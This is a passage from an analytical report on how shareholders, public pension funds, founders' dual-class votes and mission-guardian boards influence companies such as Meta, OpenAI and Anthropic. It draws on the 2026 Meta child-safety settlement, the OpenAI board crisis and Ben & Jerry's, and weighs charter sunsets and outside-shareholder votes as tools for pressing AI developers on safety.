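The states' own lawsuit could do that. Twenty-nine states sued Meta in 2023, alleging that it had designed its platforms to be addictive to minors and had hidden the risks. They also accused it of collecting data from children under 13 in breach of federal law. Meta denied the allegations. The case went to trial in Oakland in August 2026 and settled in the second week.

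NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) gives the maximum payment as $17 billion over ten years. *Meta agrees to pay up to $18B* (Ashalem de Andres and Alacaci, 2026) reports Meta's own figure of about $18 billion, of which $12.7 billion goes to the states and $5.3 billion depends on similar measures and payments by TikTok and YouTube. The judge still has to approve the agreement.

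Meta must give users under 18 a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either one. It must also hide the number of "likes" on minors' posts and offer them a feed without algorithmic personalisation. If YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar terms, the daily limit drops to one hour.

Under the settlement, an independent auditor will have broad access to Meta's information and can communicate directly with the attorneys general. Shareholders had spent years asking for figures on child safety, and state officials will now have a right to far more. National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* (2026) also describes an injunction against misleading statements about safety features. The attorneys general can enforce it directly, without proving a new breach of consumer law.

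The states would almost certainly have sued without the shareholder proposals, and after years of refusals, Meta seems very unlikely to have accepted these terms without the states. Shareholders did raise the subject a year before Haugen's leak, and their votes showed that concern had spread well beyond campaigners. But the states' case relied on evidence that shareholders did not have. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, testified that internal research found far more harmful experiences among young users than Meta disclosed. The states also confronted Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, with an internal document showing that 1.8% of teenagers used a "Take a Break" feature he had promoted in public.

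It is less clear why Meta introduced more restrictive Instagram accounts for teenagers earlier, in September 2024. By then it faced the states' suit, claims from families, proposed legislation and the shareholder proposals, and nobody outside the company can say how much each one influenced the decision.

Outside shareholders will pay for most of the settlement. They own 86.5% of Meta's equity, so their part of an $18 billion payment is about $15.6 billion, including about $240 million for Norway's fund. Zuckerberg, whose votes defeated the proposals, bears about $2.4 billion.

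### Refusing to buy

A refusal to invest affects a company most when it is selling new shares, because the money goes to the company. A company that raises $50 billion at a valuation of $1 trillion gives up 5% of its equity. If reluctant buyers push the valuation down to $800 billion, it gives up 6.25% for the same money. When investors later trade the shares among themselves, the company receives nothing. A lower share price still makes staff pay and later fundraising more expensive, but the effect is usually small. In *The Impact of Impact Investing*, Berk and van Binsbergen calculated that selling shares for ethical reasons, at around its present scale, hardly changes a company's cost of capital. They advise such investors to own the shares and vote, but this gives them little influence where a founder has most of the votes.

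Investors have won concessions from a founder before by refusing to put in money. In August 2019 the parent of the shared-office company WeWork planned to list with 20 votes for each of Adam Neumann's shares. Investors disliked both the price and the governance, and the company needed the listing to unlock a $6 billion loan. It cut Neumann's shares to ten votes each, then to three when he resigned as chief executive, and then withdrew the listing. SoftBank used the same kind of pressure to make OpenAI drop its cap on profits.

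SpaceX and Anthropic had no such shortage of buyers. Anthropic planned to sell its shares for $70 to $78 but priced them at $83, and they opened at $111.50, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Much of the demand came from index funds, which buy whatever joins their index.

Until this year, large newly listed companies usually waited weeks or months to join the main indexes. Before SpaceX listed, Nasdaq and FTSE Russell, which compile some of the most widely followed indexes, shortened that wait.

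| Index | When a very large new company can join | Minimum in public hands | Anthropic's entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq-100 | After about 15 trading days, if its market value ranks with the top 40 members | 10% of shares before the 2026 changes, which let SpaceX in with much less | 21 December 2026 |
| Russell 1000 | After five trading days, if the shares on sale are worth enough | 5% of shares and 5% of votes, within 12 months | After trading on 11 December 2026 |
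| S&P 500 | After 12 months, and only with positive earnings | 10% of shares | At least a year away |

Anthropic could have joined the first two indexes sooner, but its listing fell close to their regular December reviews. More than $800 billion tracks the Nasdaq-100, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Enter Nasdaq-100 Alongside December Reconstitution* (2026). The analytics firm Intropic estimates that by the end of 2026, index-tracking funds will buy up to 30% of the 980 million shares Anthropic offered, worth up to about $24 billion at the offer price.

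If the six public funds discussed earlier had refused to buy 3% of the offering, roughly the proportion of Meta's ordinary shares they own, they would have withheld about $2.4 billion. Index funds alone would have bought ten times as much. At SpaceX, index funds and retail investors took nearly half of the shares sold, according to Khaleej Times' *From SpaceX to Anthropic, markets have a new playbook for mega-share debuts* (2026). Other funds bought early because they knew the index funds would have to follow.

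Investors have some influence over index rules. In 2017, FTSE Russell began requiring that the public hold at least 5% of a company's votes, after clients told it that companies selling shares with little or no voting power did not belong in its indexes. Early in 2026 it asked whether to relax that minimum for the largest companies, but too few clients agreed. *Russell US Equity Indexes* (2026) therefore keeps the rule and gives 12 months' grace to companies whose existing holders cannot yet sell their shares.

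SpaceX needed the grace period because the roughly 640 million shares it sold carry about 1% of the votes, below the 5% minimum. All the Class A shares that Musk doesn't own carry about 10%, so SpaceX should pass once enough of those holders are free to sell. The minimum keeps out companies that sell almost no votes to the public, but it still admits a company whose founder has 82% of the votes.

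Two days before SpaceX listed, four state and city officials responsible for more than $600 billion asked FTSE Russell to pause its fast-entry rule and warned that they would keep reviewing their use of its indexes. In the New York City Comptroller's *Letter to the London Stock Exchange Group and FTSE Russell Re* (2026), they said the new rules let in companies with "virtually no public voting rights", which is true at entry but ignores the test 12 months later. Their stronger point was that index funds would have to buy at prices the underwriters were still allowed to support. SpaceX joined the Russell 1000 anyway, about a week after its debut.

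S&P had decided differently a few days before the letter. After its own consultation, it kept its waiting period, earnings test and minimum for publicly traded shares. CalPERS has about $32 billion in S&P 500 funds, which will therefore not buy SpaceX or Anthropic for now. A public fund can also pay a manager to track a custom index that excludes a particular company, but it risks earning less than its peers if that company does well.

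### Getting a proposal onto the ballot

In November 2025, the SEC's staff stopped assessing companies' reasons for excluding shareholder proposals under Rule 14a-8, but they still sent a letter of no objection to any company that stated, without qualification, that it had a reasonable basis for the exclusion. They stopped sending those letters in August 2026. According to Mondaq's *From No-Action To No Response* (2026), a company must still file its reasons with the SEC at least 80 days before it files its final proxy statement and send the proponent a copy.

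Companies did not exclude shareholder proposals as freely in the 2026 season as many proponents had expected. A&O Shearman counts 627 proposals, of which 398 (63.5%) went to a vote, compared with 60% the year before. But the total number of proposals fell by 19%. Social proposals, which include many AI requests, dropped from 209 to 141, and environmental ones from 110 to 75, while governance proposals rose by about 21%. Some proponents probably gave up on subjects that they expected companies to exclude.

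Six proponents sued over the exclusion of their proposals, though such suits had been rare for roughly half a century. Three cases settled, companies essentially won two, and a proponent won one. In one of the settled cases, New York pension funds sued AT&T for excluding their request for workforce diversity data, and AT&T quickly agreed to put the request on the ballot. A large public fund can afford such a suit, unlike most individual shareholders and small charities, and the threat of one in the weeks before an annual meeting gives it some bargaining power.

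The rule stays in force until the SEC finalizes its proposal to abolish it. A&O Shearman thinks the proposal is unlikely to affect the 2027 proxy season. Opponents of the proposal have turned to Congress, and on 1 December McRitchie (2026) published talking points in *Lobby Day* for meetings with members of Congress.

One of the SEC's arguments for abolishing the shareholder-proposal rule is weak at controlled companies. The SEC cites the small number of proposals that win a majority as a sign that proponents often pursue interests other shareholders do not share. At Alphabet, the proposal for one vote per share lost despite support from 96% of outside votes. If the rule is abolished, state law and company documents will decide who can put proposals on the ballot, and a controller with most of the votes has a large say in what those documents contain.

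A companion proposal would also make campaigning harder. Shareholders who urge others to vote a certain way without collecting proxies can currently file their letters with the SEC as "notices of exempt solicitation", where any investor can find them. The SEC wants to end both the requirement and the option to file these notices. Funds could still publish letters on their own websites, but would reach a smaller audience. They could also send their own proxy cards for a single proposal without nominating any directors. National Law Review's *SEC Staff Updates Policies on Shareholder Proposals* (2026) calls these "zero-slate" campaigns and predicts more of them, though they are expensive.

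### Roe's case against relying on shareholders

Mark Roe, a Harvard law professor, doubts that better tactics would help. As big investors moved from picking stocks to owning the whole market, hope grew that they would restrain harmful companies where the government had not. Such an investor, often called a universal owner, has a financial reason to do this because it loses money when one of its companies harms the others. Roe (2026) argues in *Why Shareholder-Driven Corporate Social Responsibility Failed* that the political forces that block regulation will also attack investors who try to do the same job.

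Roe's main evidence is BlackRock's conflict with Texas. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, had pressed companies on climate change, and Texas officials treated this as hostility to the state's oil industry. They put BlackRock on a list of firms that state funds should avoid, and in 2024 the state's school fund withdrew $8.5 billion. BlackRock's support for environmental and social proposals fell from about 47% in 2021 to about 4% in 2024. Other investors retreated as well. Ballotpedia (2026) reports that support for such proposals peaked in 2021 and that none had passed in the 2026 season by mid-June. According to Altiorem's summary of the paper, Roe concludes that direct political action is the only viable route to broad change.

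Meta's settlement fits this argument well because elected attorneys general achieved what shareholders could not. But Roe's evidence is strongest for private managers, who lose business when they offend a state. The officials who run New York's and Illinois's funds answer to voters who mostly approve of this kind of pressure, and they kept filing proposals and writing letters in 2026. Other public funds, including the Texas school fund, are on the other side of the fight, so a nationwide coalition would be hard to hold together on any subject that divides the parties.

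Defenders of shareholder pressure can also reply that Roe writes about broad social change, while most engagement is narrower. The investor studied by Dimson, Karakaş and Li asked one company at a time for a specific change, often with a financial argument, and succeeded in nearly a fifth of its attempts. That approach could be a reasonable way to get an AI developer to publish its incident reports, though it is a poor substitute for climate policy.

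AI may also divide the parties less than climate change does. A conservative group's proposal on outside data in AI won more support from outside shareholders in 2026 than any other AI proposal at Alphabet or Meta, so some investors who usually disagree with the group must have voted for it. But the proposal asked only for a report. Texas acted against BlackRock when investors' demands threatened an industry's income, and no AI proposal at these companies has yet asked for anything that expensive.

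## Does shielding managers from shareholders make AI development safer?

There is little evidence that shielding managers from shareholders makes AI development safer. Protection from shareholders allows a company's leaders to put safety ahead of profit, but it doesn't make them want to, and it doesn't protect them from pressure from employees, suppliers or competitors. At AI developers, the people with this protection are either founders with extra votes, as at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, or mission guardians, such as the OpenAI Foundation's directors and Anthropic's trustees. Mission guardians have no duty to maximise profit and hold power over a company to protect its stated mission.

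### The case for a shield

According to the argument for shielding managers, a careful developer spends staff time and computing power on tests, delays some models and gives up some products. Shareholders would rather have the money, and if they had the votes, they would replace managers who spent it this way. Managers whom shareholders can't remove would therefore be free to spend on safety, and would do so.

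Some safety precautions save shareholders money, because a company that hurts people can end up paying for the harm. Meta's child safety settlement will cost its outside shareholders about $15.6 billion, so they would have gained from cheaper precautions years earlier. Managers don't need protection from shareholders to spend money on precautions that benefit them.

The argument is strongest for harms so large that the company could never pay for them. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion can release a model that would add $50 billion to its value. There is a 1% chance that the model causes a disaster, which would bankrupt the developer and destroy $10 trillion of value at other companies. The developer's shareholders expect to gain

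0.99 × 50 − 0.01 × 1,000 = $39.5 billion,

so they would favour the release. The expected loss at other companies is 0.01 × 10,000 = $100 billion, about two and a half times as much. Shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, so most of the disaster doesn't enter their calculation.

Shareholders may also sacrifice safety even if they care about it. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described why in 2017, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review* (2025), applies their idea to AI developers. Suppose a buyer who plans to run the company in a more harmful way offers a shareholder $10,000 more than their shares are worth. The shareholder would give up $50,000 to prevent the harm. But if there is only a 1 in 10,000 chance that their shares decide whether the bid succeeds, refusing the offer is worth only $5 to them on average,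 so they sell, as do others who feel the same way.

Directors can foresee this, and many also believe that the law requires them to maximise value, so they give up costly principles before a bidder appears. Hart and Zingales called this "amoral drift" and suggested that a founder could prevent it by writing the company's principles into its charter, keeping shares with extra votes, or setting up a board like that of a charitable foundation. AI developers have tried all of these.

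### What studies of founder control have found

Researchers have studied founders with extra votes much more than mission guardians, but they have mostly measured what the companies are worth. *Extreme Governance* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2010) uses a comprehensive list of American companies with dual-class shares. In an ordinary company, someone with 30% of the shares has 30% of the votes, so the effects of ownership and control are hard to separate. Dual-class shares make it possible to separate them. The paper finds that companies were worth more when insiders had a larger economic stake, and less when insiders had more voting power.

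The study's strongest results come from simple comparisons, which can't show whether control lowers a company's value or founders of less valuable companies keep more control. To try to separate these explanations, the study uses outside factors that predict whether a company has dual-class shares.

The valuation of dual-class companies also seems to depend on their age. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2022) compares each American dual-class company that listed between 1980 and 2019 with a similar company with one vote per share. It uses Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to the value of its assets. At the end of the year in which they listed, dual-class companies had a Q that was 14% higher on average. The premium then shrank, and after seven to nine years it had become a discount.

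The premium was largest at companies still managed by relatively young founders. The discount grew fastest where the gap between insiders' votes and their economic stake had widened. These results fit the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel's 2017 argument against permanent control. They accepted that a founder's vision may justify full control when a company lists. But they argued that the vision becomes less useful as the company matures, and that founders who sell shares while keeping their votes bear a shrinking share of the losses from their mistakes.

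A founder also has little reason to give up the extra votes when they stop being useful. If one vote per share would make Meta more valuable, Zuckerberg would receive 13.5% of the gain, matching his economic stake, but lose his control. Cremers and colleagues found that only about 20% of dual-class companies moved to a single class within ten years of listing. They therefore lean towards a rule letting outside shareholders vote after seven years on whether to keep the structure. The Council of Institutional Investors also favours a seven-year period.

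Cremers and colleagues warn that their results don't prove that extra votes cause the premium or the later discount. Founders of companies that investors are eager to buy may be able to insist on extra votes. Those companies would then be valued highly at first and less highly once the excitement faded, whatever their voting structure.

*The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026), the newest survey of this research, reaches no firm conclusion about company value. It also presents new data on 3,290 American listings since 2000. The proportion with unequal votes rose from about 10% in 2000 to about 35% in 2025, mostly among technology companies with venture capital backing and founders in charge. Chief executives at companies with unequal votes did not stay in office longer than those at other companies, which is surprising if the extra votes are meant to keep founders in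 their jobs.

Adams and Ferreira explain this partly with economic theory. Someone who wants to take over a company with one vote per share has to buy about half of it. The current controller knows more than the buyer about what the shares are worth and can hold out for a high price, so a sale that would benefit both may never happen. If a small block of shares carries most of the votes, the two sides have fewer shares to negotiate over, and control may pass more easily to someone who would run the company better. This theory doesn't fit Alphabet or Meta well, because a founder's ten-vote shares there generally become one-vote shares when an outsider buys them.

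None of this research measures safety, and a company's value is a poor substitute. If a founder spent $5 billion on safety work that mainly protected the public, the company would probably be worth less, and the data would not distinguish this from $5 billion wasted on a hobby. A premium is just as ambiguous, since investors may be paying for a founder who moves fast. Adams and Ferreira point out that any arrangement that protects leaders with good judgment also protects those without it. They quote Musk, who wanted more control of Tesla because he did not want to build a "robot army" and then lose his position on the advice of firms that tell shareholders how to vote.

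### Ben & Jerry's, 2000 to 2025

Fried and Reiter know of only one company, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, that gave mission guardians power over investors before OpenAI and Anthropic did. Its founders, Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield, ran it with openly progressive aims and kept control through dual-class shares after it went public in 1984. By 1999 the shares had fallen nearly 50% from their peak, and in 2000 Unilever bought the company.

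To get the deal, Unilever agreed to an unusual board, on which it filled two of the 11 seats and the other nine directors chose their own successors. This independent board had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and brand integrity, and could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably thought inconsistent with that integrity. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations.

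For about 20 years the two sides settled their disputes in private. According to the board, Unilever kept a Vermont factory open in 2008 after the directors objected to closing it. The arrangement broke down over Israel, where a local businessman, Avi Zinger, had made and sold the ice cream under licence since the late 1980s.

The board, under its chair Anuradha Mittal, wanted to end sales in Israeli-controlled territories beyond the country's 1967 borders. Zinger could not easily do this, because Israeli law prohibits companies from refusing to sell to people because of where they live. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a line saying the brand would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The board publicly objected that it had not agreed to this.

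The decision soon hurt Unilever's investors. More than 30 American states had laws against doing business with companies that boycott Israel, and at least six told their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. New York State's fund sold $111 million of stock. Unilever also lost almost $10 billion of market value within a short period, but it published disappointing results at about the same time, so the boycott probably explains only part of the fall.

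In June 2022 Unilever gave Zinger the permanent right to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories. The board sued Unilever, settled, and sued again in 2024. Unilever separated its ice cream brands into the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which began trading in December 2025. Magnum limited the independent directors to nine years and counted time already served, which removed Mittal and two others. The rest resigned because they would not sign Magnum's code of conduct. By January 2026 only the company's two appointees were left, and the former directors were challenging the changes in court.

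Fried and Reiter call the outcome "double trouble" because the guardians harmed investors and also got the opposite of what they wanted. They also argue that the company's historical mission, which included sustainability and charity, never included a position on Israel. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

Van den Hoek (2025) reads the same history more favourably. *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* compares several ways to protect a social mission and finds that the independent directors' control of their own board was surprisingly durable and worked far better than promises in contracts. Magnum's changes came after that article and weaken its case, unless the former directors win in court.

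The case is also a doubtful example of guardians with too much power. The board could object to how Unilever used the brand, but Unilever controlled the business and handed the Israeli part to someone else. A board with more power might have carried out the boycott, which would have cost Unilever at least as much but achieved the guardians' aim.

### OpenAI's dismissal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board had far more formal power in November 2023. It fully controlled the business, and its directors' only clear obligation was to the mission. Three of the six directors worked for OpenAI: Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a scientist at the RAND Corporation; and Adam D'Angelo, a technology executive.

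On 17 November the directors other than Brockman told Altman on a video call that they were dismissing him. They said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned as president the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

The directors seem to have acted partly because they thought Altman was turning research into products too quickly and without telling them enough. For example, they learned of ChatGPT's release only afterwards. Personal conflicts may also have played a part. Altman had clashed with Toner over a paper in which she criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's.

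Microsoft, Thrive Capital and other investors immediately pressed for Altman's return. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the directors that their duty could not include letting the company die. One director replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". On 19 November the board appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the video service Twitch, to replace Murati. Microsoft then said it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI laboratory and promised jobs to all of OpenAI's staff.

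The next day more than nine in ten employees threatened to follow them unless the board resigned. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, count nearly 670 signatures from 700 employees, while Fried and Reiter count 700 from 770. Murati and Sutskever, who had helped to remove Altman, both signed. On 22 November the board gave in and Altman returned. D'Angelo was the only director to stay on, joined by Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.

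Employees had a lot of money at stake. OpenAI paid them partly in equity, and investors had been planning to buy some of it. After the dismissal, these investors began to pull out and considered valuing the company's equity at zero. In February 2024, Thrive completed a purchase of employees' equity at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Employees may also have been loyal to Altman or thought the board had behaved badly. In their letter, they rejected the view that OpenAI was moving too fast to be safe.

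Microsoft had similar leverage, because it supplied OpenAI's computing power. Altman had told an interviewer some months earlier that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut it off. The investors couldn't vote out the directors, but they didn't need to, because the structure didn't protect the board from losing the people and computing power that the company depended on.

### Why Hershey and Novo Nordisk are different

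Other companies have had similar structures for a long time without a crisis. A charitable trust controls the chocolate maker Hershey and chooses all its directors. The trustees choose their own successors, as the OpenAI Foundation's directors do. The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints a majority of the shareholder-elected directors at Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company.

Fried and Reiter argue that these examples should not reassure investors in OpenAI, because the controllers want much the same thing as other shareholders. Hershey's trust exists to support a school with the income from its shares, so the trustees would breach their duty to the school if they chose directors who sacrificed profit for some other cause. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's first aim is to provide a stable basis for the company's business. It also aims to fund medical research and scientific and humanitarian work,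 which it can only do if the company keeps making money.

By contrast, the OpenAI Foundation's mission could require it to stop a profitable project. Its stake in the company gives it some interest in profit, since its directors can spend the proceeds on causes they care about. That interest makes a crisis less likely, but it also gives the directors a reason to allow a risky release.

Stable control at Hershey and Novo Nordisk is weak evidence about AI safety, because their controllers have seldom had to choose between mission and profit. Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia have controllers with a social mission, but no outside investors who could object.

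According to studies cited in the *Harvard Law Review* chapter, companies owned by foundations do relatively well commercially, and keeping the foundation's directors separate from the company's managers seems to help protect the mission. OpenAI does badly on this measure because most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Anthropic does better, since none of its trustees is a director. But the same research suggests that foundations do well when their directors come to feel like owners, and according to the chapter, Anthropic's trustees probably won't, because they serve one-year terms.

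### Do mission guardians do too much or too little?

Critics of mission guardians usually expect them to do too little. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter attributes this to "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who own part of the company and can also cripple it by leaving. Employees and suppliers ordinarily tend to prefer a stable company, because they lose their jobs or payments if it fails, but owning stock lets them gain from risk-taking. OpenAI and Anthropic took power away from shareholders, but they used shares to pay people who have far more leverage than shareholders do.

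The chapter discusses rewarding employees for caution by giving them more shares after three years if the developer has met its safety targets and fewer if it has not. But safety is hard to measure, and a board that had drifted from its mission could adjust the figures, so the chapter suggests having an outside body, such as Anthropic's trust, judge the results instead. Three years is also too short to account for harms that might appear a decade later, and few employees would accept a much longer wait.

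Another remedy is to pay employees and suppliers in cash, which the company could raise with special kinds of debt. One kind is forgiven if the company meets its social goals. Another pays low interest and converts into shares if the founders abandon the mission. In either case, abandoning the mission would cost the existing shareholders money. Finding enough investors who would accept such terms is difficult, especially for a company that needs tens of billions of dollars.

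Fried and Reiter agree that guardians may do too little, but they think critics have overlooked the danger that guardians will do too much. Nobody can vote guardians out, and no pay scheme can reward them for serving a goal as vague as the benefit of humanity. They may therefore take drastic steps that harm investors and defeat their own purpose. At OpenAI, all but one of the directors who dismissed Altman lost their seats, he got his job back, and safety-minded researchers, including Sutskever and Murati, later left to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter see Anthropic's failsafe as a sensible protection against such drastic steps, although it also makes the trustees more likely to do too little.

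The sample has only three companies whose guardians can override investors for a mission that conflicts sharply with profit. At two of them, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, investors had no way to remove the guardians, and both had a public crisis. If each such arrangement had only a 50% chance of a crisis, both would still have one a quarter of the time. The third, Anthropic, has not had one, but its trust dates only from 2023, and Ben & Jerry's went about 20 years without a crisis.

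It is also doubtful that OpenAI's board did lasting harm to investors or to safety. Investors' money was at risk for five days, and three months later the company was worth nearly three times as much as the year before. OpenAI may have become less safe, but nobody can know what Altman and the researchers would have done if the board had kept him.

Both theories fit the same events. Guardians usually leave the company alone because they know a confrontation would be damaging. When they do act, they have often waited so long that only a drastic step is left, and employees or owners with other kinds of power defeat them. Fried and Reiter expect OpenAI's present directors to be cautious about confronting investors, because rivals have caught up and engineers could take an abandoned project elsewhere. They think the risk of another crisis will grow over the decades, as new people with unpredictable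 concerns take over.

This suggests giving guardians limited powers that they can use routinely. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, for example, has requested two delays and met no resistance, according to its chair. Delaying one model threatens employees' wealth much less than dismissing the chief executive would. But the details are not public, so outsiders can't judge how much the delays improved safety.

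Guardians at one or two companies may also achieve little if rival companies have none. Fried and Reiter expect unguarded companies to take up any profitable projects the guarded ones abandon. In that case, a delay reduces the risk only if the careful company is ahead or others follow its example.

### Would shareholders push for caution?

Public funds own shares in thousands of companies, so they don't fit the argument for a shield, in which shareholders are a single group that wants profit from one company. Norway's fund, for example, owns about 1.2% of Alphabet and on average 1.5% of all the world's listed companies. In the earlier example, a fund with 1.2% of the developer and 1.5% of other companies would expect to gain about $0.47 billion from releasing the model (1.2% of $39.5 billion) and lose $1.5 billion on its other shares (1.5% of $100 billion). It should therefore oppose the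 release.

More generally, if a fund owns a fraction *a* of the developer and *b* of the other companies, it gains from the release only if

39.5*a* > 100*b*,

which means that its share of the developer must be more than about 2.5 times its share of everything else. A founder who owns 13.5% of the developer and little else would expect to gain about $5.3 billion. In this example, removing the fund's influence and leaving the decision to the founder makes the outcome less safe.

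The fund also loses less than a founder does if a delay sends customers to a rival, because it probably owns shares in the rival too. But diversification can also give the fund a reason to favour speed. If a new model would make thousands of other companies more productive, the fund would share in those gains and might want the release sooner than the developer's own shareholders do.

Hart and Zingales' example also has a different outcome if shareholders vote instead of selling. A shareholder who sells is certain to get the extra $10,000, while refusing to sell would almost certainly not prevent the harm. A vote in favor makes a difference only if it decides the result, in which case it brings about both the gain and the harm. A shareholder who would give up $50,000 to prevent the harm therefore votes to prevent it. The example is a good reason to protect a company from takeover bids but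 a weak reason to take away its shareholders' votes.

In practice, public funds have shown little of this caution. The AI proposals on recent ballots asked for reports or oversight, not for delayed models, and Norway's fund would probably vote against a stricter request. Some funds also have political duties that outweigh the mission of any one company, as Unilever found when state pension funds sold its shares. A fund manager judged against a stock index may also care more about this year's return than about a small chance of disaster.

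In 2024, Zuckerberg's votes defeated a child safety proposal that most of Meta's outside shareholders probably backed. The proposal concerned social media and asked for targets and figures rather than a change to the product. But the vote shows that shielding managers from shareholders can block pressure for safety as well as for profit.

The owners with the most influence over private AI developers are unlike public funds. Microsoft owned nearly half of OpenAI's business in 2023 and used OpenAI's technology in its own products. OpenAI's employees had much of their wealth in the company and were waiting to sell some of their stake. Both campaigned for Altman's return. The claim that shareholders resist caution looks right for these owners, but restricting their votes doesn't solve the problem, because most of their influence didn't come from voting.

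### What Anthropic's managers did in 2026

Anthropic's managers have made at least two decisions under the protection of its structure that bear on this question, and they support different answers. In February 2026 the company loosened its safety policy. It had previously paused work on models that might be dangerous, but according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fried and Reiter cite, Anthropic said it would no longer do so if a competitor had released a comparable or better model.

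Fried and Reiter attribute the change in Anthropic's pausing policy to competition. Neither the trust nor extra votes for the founders could have prevented that pressure. The new policy may be reasonable, since pausing does little good if a similar model is already on the market. But it means that the least careful leading developer can determine when Anthropic stops pausing. Anthropic made this change even though its structure allowed it to put its mission ahead of profit.

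In the same month, Anthropic refused Pentagon terms that would have removed its limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its managers were therefore willing to risk its government business for at least some of their principles. But the refusal concerned what a customer could do with a model, not how carefully Anthropic developed it. A company whose managers were not shielded from shareholders might have made the same choice if it thought its employees and other customers would approve.

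Both decisions came before the listing, when the founders did not yet have 50.1% of the general votes, so these managers made them with less protection from shareholders than they have now.

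## What terms would give a public fund a real say?

Public funds cannot buy enough ordinary shares to outvote the founders of Alphabet, Meta or SpaceX, or Founder LLC at Anthropic. To have a say, a fund needs terms that ordinary shares don't carry, written into a charter, a contract or a law. In most cases the people who control the company have to agree to those terms.

### Time limits on extra votes

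A time-based sunset ends a founder's extra votes on a fixed date. The Council of Institutional Investors wants that date to fall within seven years of a listing unless each class of stock votes to extend it.

Before a listing, the founders and the board can write a limit on unequal votes into the charter. Afterwards, nobody can undo them without the controller's consent, as Adams and Ferreira point out. The SEC may also lack the authority to impose a limit. In 1990 a federal appeals court struck down its rule on shareholder voting rights, ruling that the agency had exceeded its authority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Dual Class Stock*. The council has therefore petitioned the NYSE and Nasdaq and drafted a federal bill. Some countries are stricter. Minerva Analytics' *The Dual-Class Debate* (2025) lists Japan, Hong Kong and India as requiring sunsets, and Australia and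 Colombia as banning unequal votes.

Unequal votes are common among new American listings. Of the 90 companies that listed in 2025, 37 had them, including 15 of the 31 technology companies (Ritter, *Initial Public Offerings*, 2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini reviewed 45 listings for its *2025 Technology and Life Sciences IPO Report*. Of the 21 companies with several classes of stock, 16 had a sunset. Seven of these sunsets could be triggered only by an event, such as a founder's death or a fall in the high-vote shares' proportion of the stock. The other nine also had a time limit.

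Time limits are rarer among companies that listed earlier. Jenkins (2025) reports in *Dual Class* that Minerva counted 259 American companies with unequal votes, of which 24 had a time limit and six met the seven-year standard. The breakdown of those limits by length adds up to 34 companies instead of 24, but even 34 would be only 13% of the 259.

The effect of a seven-year limit depends on how much stock the founder owns. With one vote per share, Zuckerberg would have 13.5% of Meta's votes, while Musk would still have about 46% of SpaceX's, counting his restricted shares. If SpaceX's other shareholders cast 80% of their votes, Musk would cast 52% of the total and win. At Anthropic, a seven-year limit would end the founders' 50.1% in November 2033 but would not affect the trust's four board seats.

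The main objection is that founders can get the sunset date postponed. Minerva Analytics found that the advertising technology company The Trade Desk and the payments company Wise both extended their sunsets by bundling the extension with unrelated proposals. The council's version would make this harder, because outside holders would vote on the extension as a separate class. Seven years may also be too long to matter for AI. thezvi expects Anthropic's founders' share to outlast the period in which the company expects AI to transform the world, and a limit in 2033 could also come too late.

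A compulsory limit might also keep companies private. Adams and Ferreira note that founders who can't separate votes from ownership may raise less money from the public. Buyers have also had little reason to insist on a limit. In Ritter's data for 1980 to 2024, technology companies with unequal votes beat the market by about 14 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class of shares trailed it by 15.

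### Binding votes by outside shareholders

A charter or a law can require that a particular decision win a majority of the votes cast by outside shareholders. The controller still votes, but cannot pass the decision alone. Delaware offers controllers this procedure for deals with their own company, and India requires it for some decisions.

India's experience is discouraging. IiAS's *Shareholder Voting and Outcomes for the NIFTY-500 Companies 2025* (2026) covers more than 5,000 resolutions at large Indian companies. Promoters, as founders and other controlling owners are called in India, hold close to half of the shares on average and vote almost unanimously in favour, and most resolutions pass. IiAS concludes that the safeguards have only partly offset this concentration of control. One limit is that the rule protects outsiders only on the matters it names.

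Such a vote would work as a veto at the AI developers. It would have stopped Google's 2012 plan for non-voting shares, but it would not have given Alphabet one vote per share, because only the board can propose a charter change.

A stronger version would require the board to act on any shareholder proposal that wins a majority of outside votes. Under that rule, the proposals for one vote per share would have succeeded at Alphabet and Meta in 2025 and 2026, and the 2024 child safety proposal at Meta probably would have too. None of the AI proposals at either company in those years would have succeeded, since the best of them got about 46% of outside votes. Public funds would still need many allies, because the six large funds discussed earlier have about 1.2% of Meta's votes, which is 3% of the outside vote.

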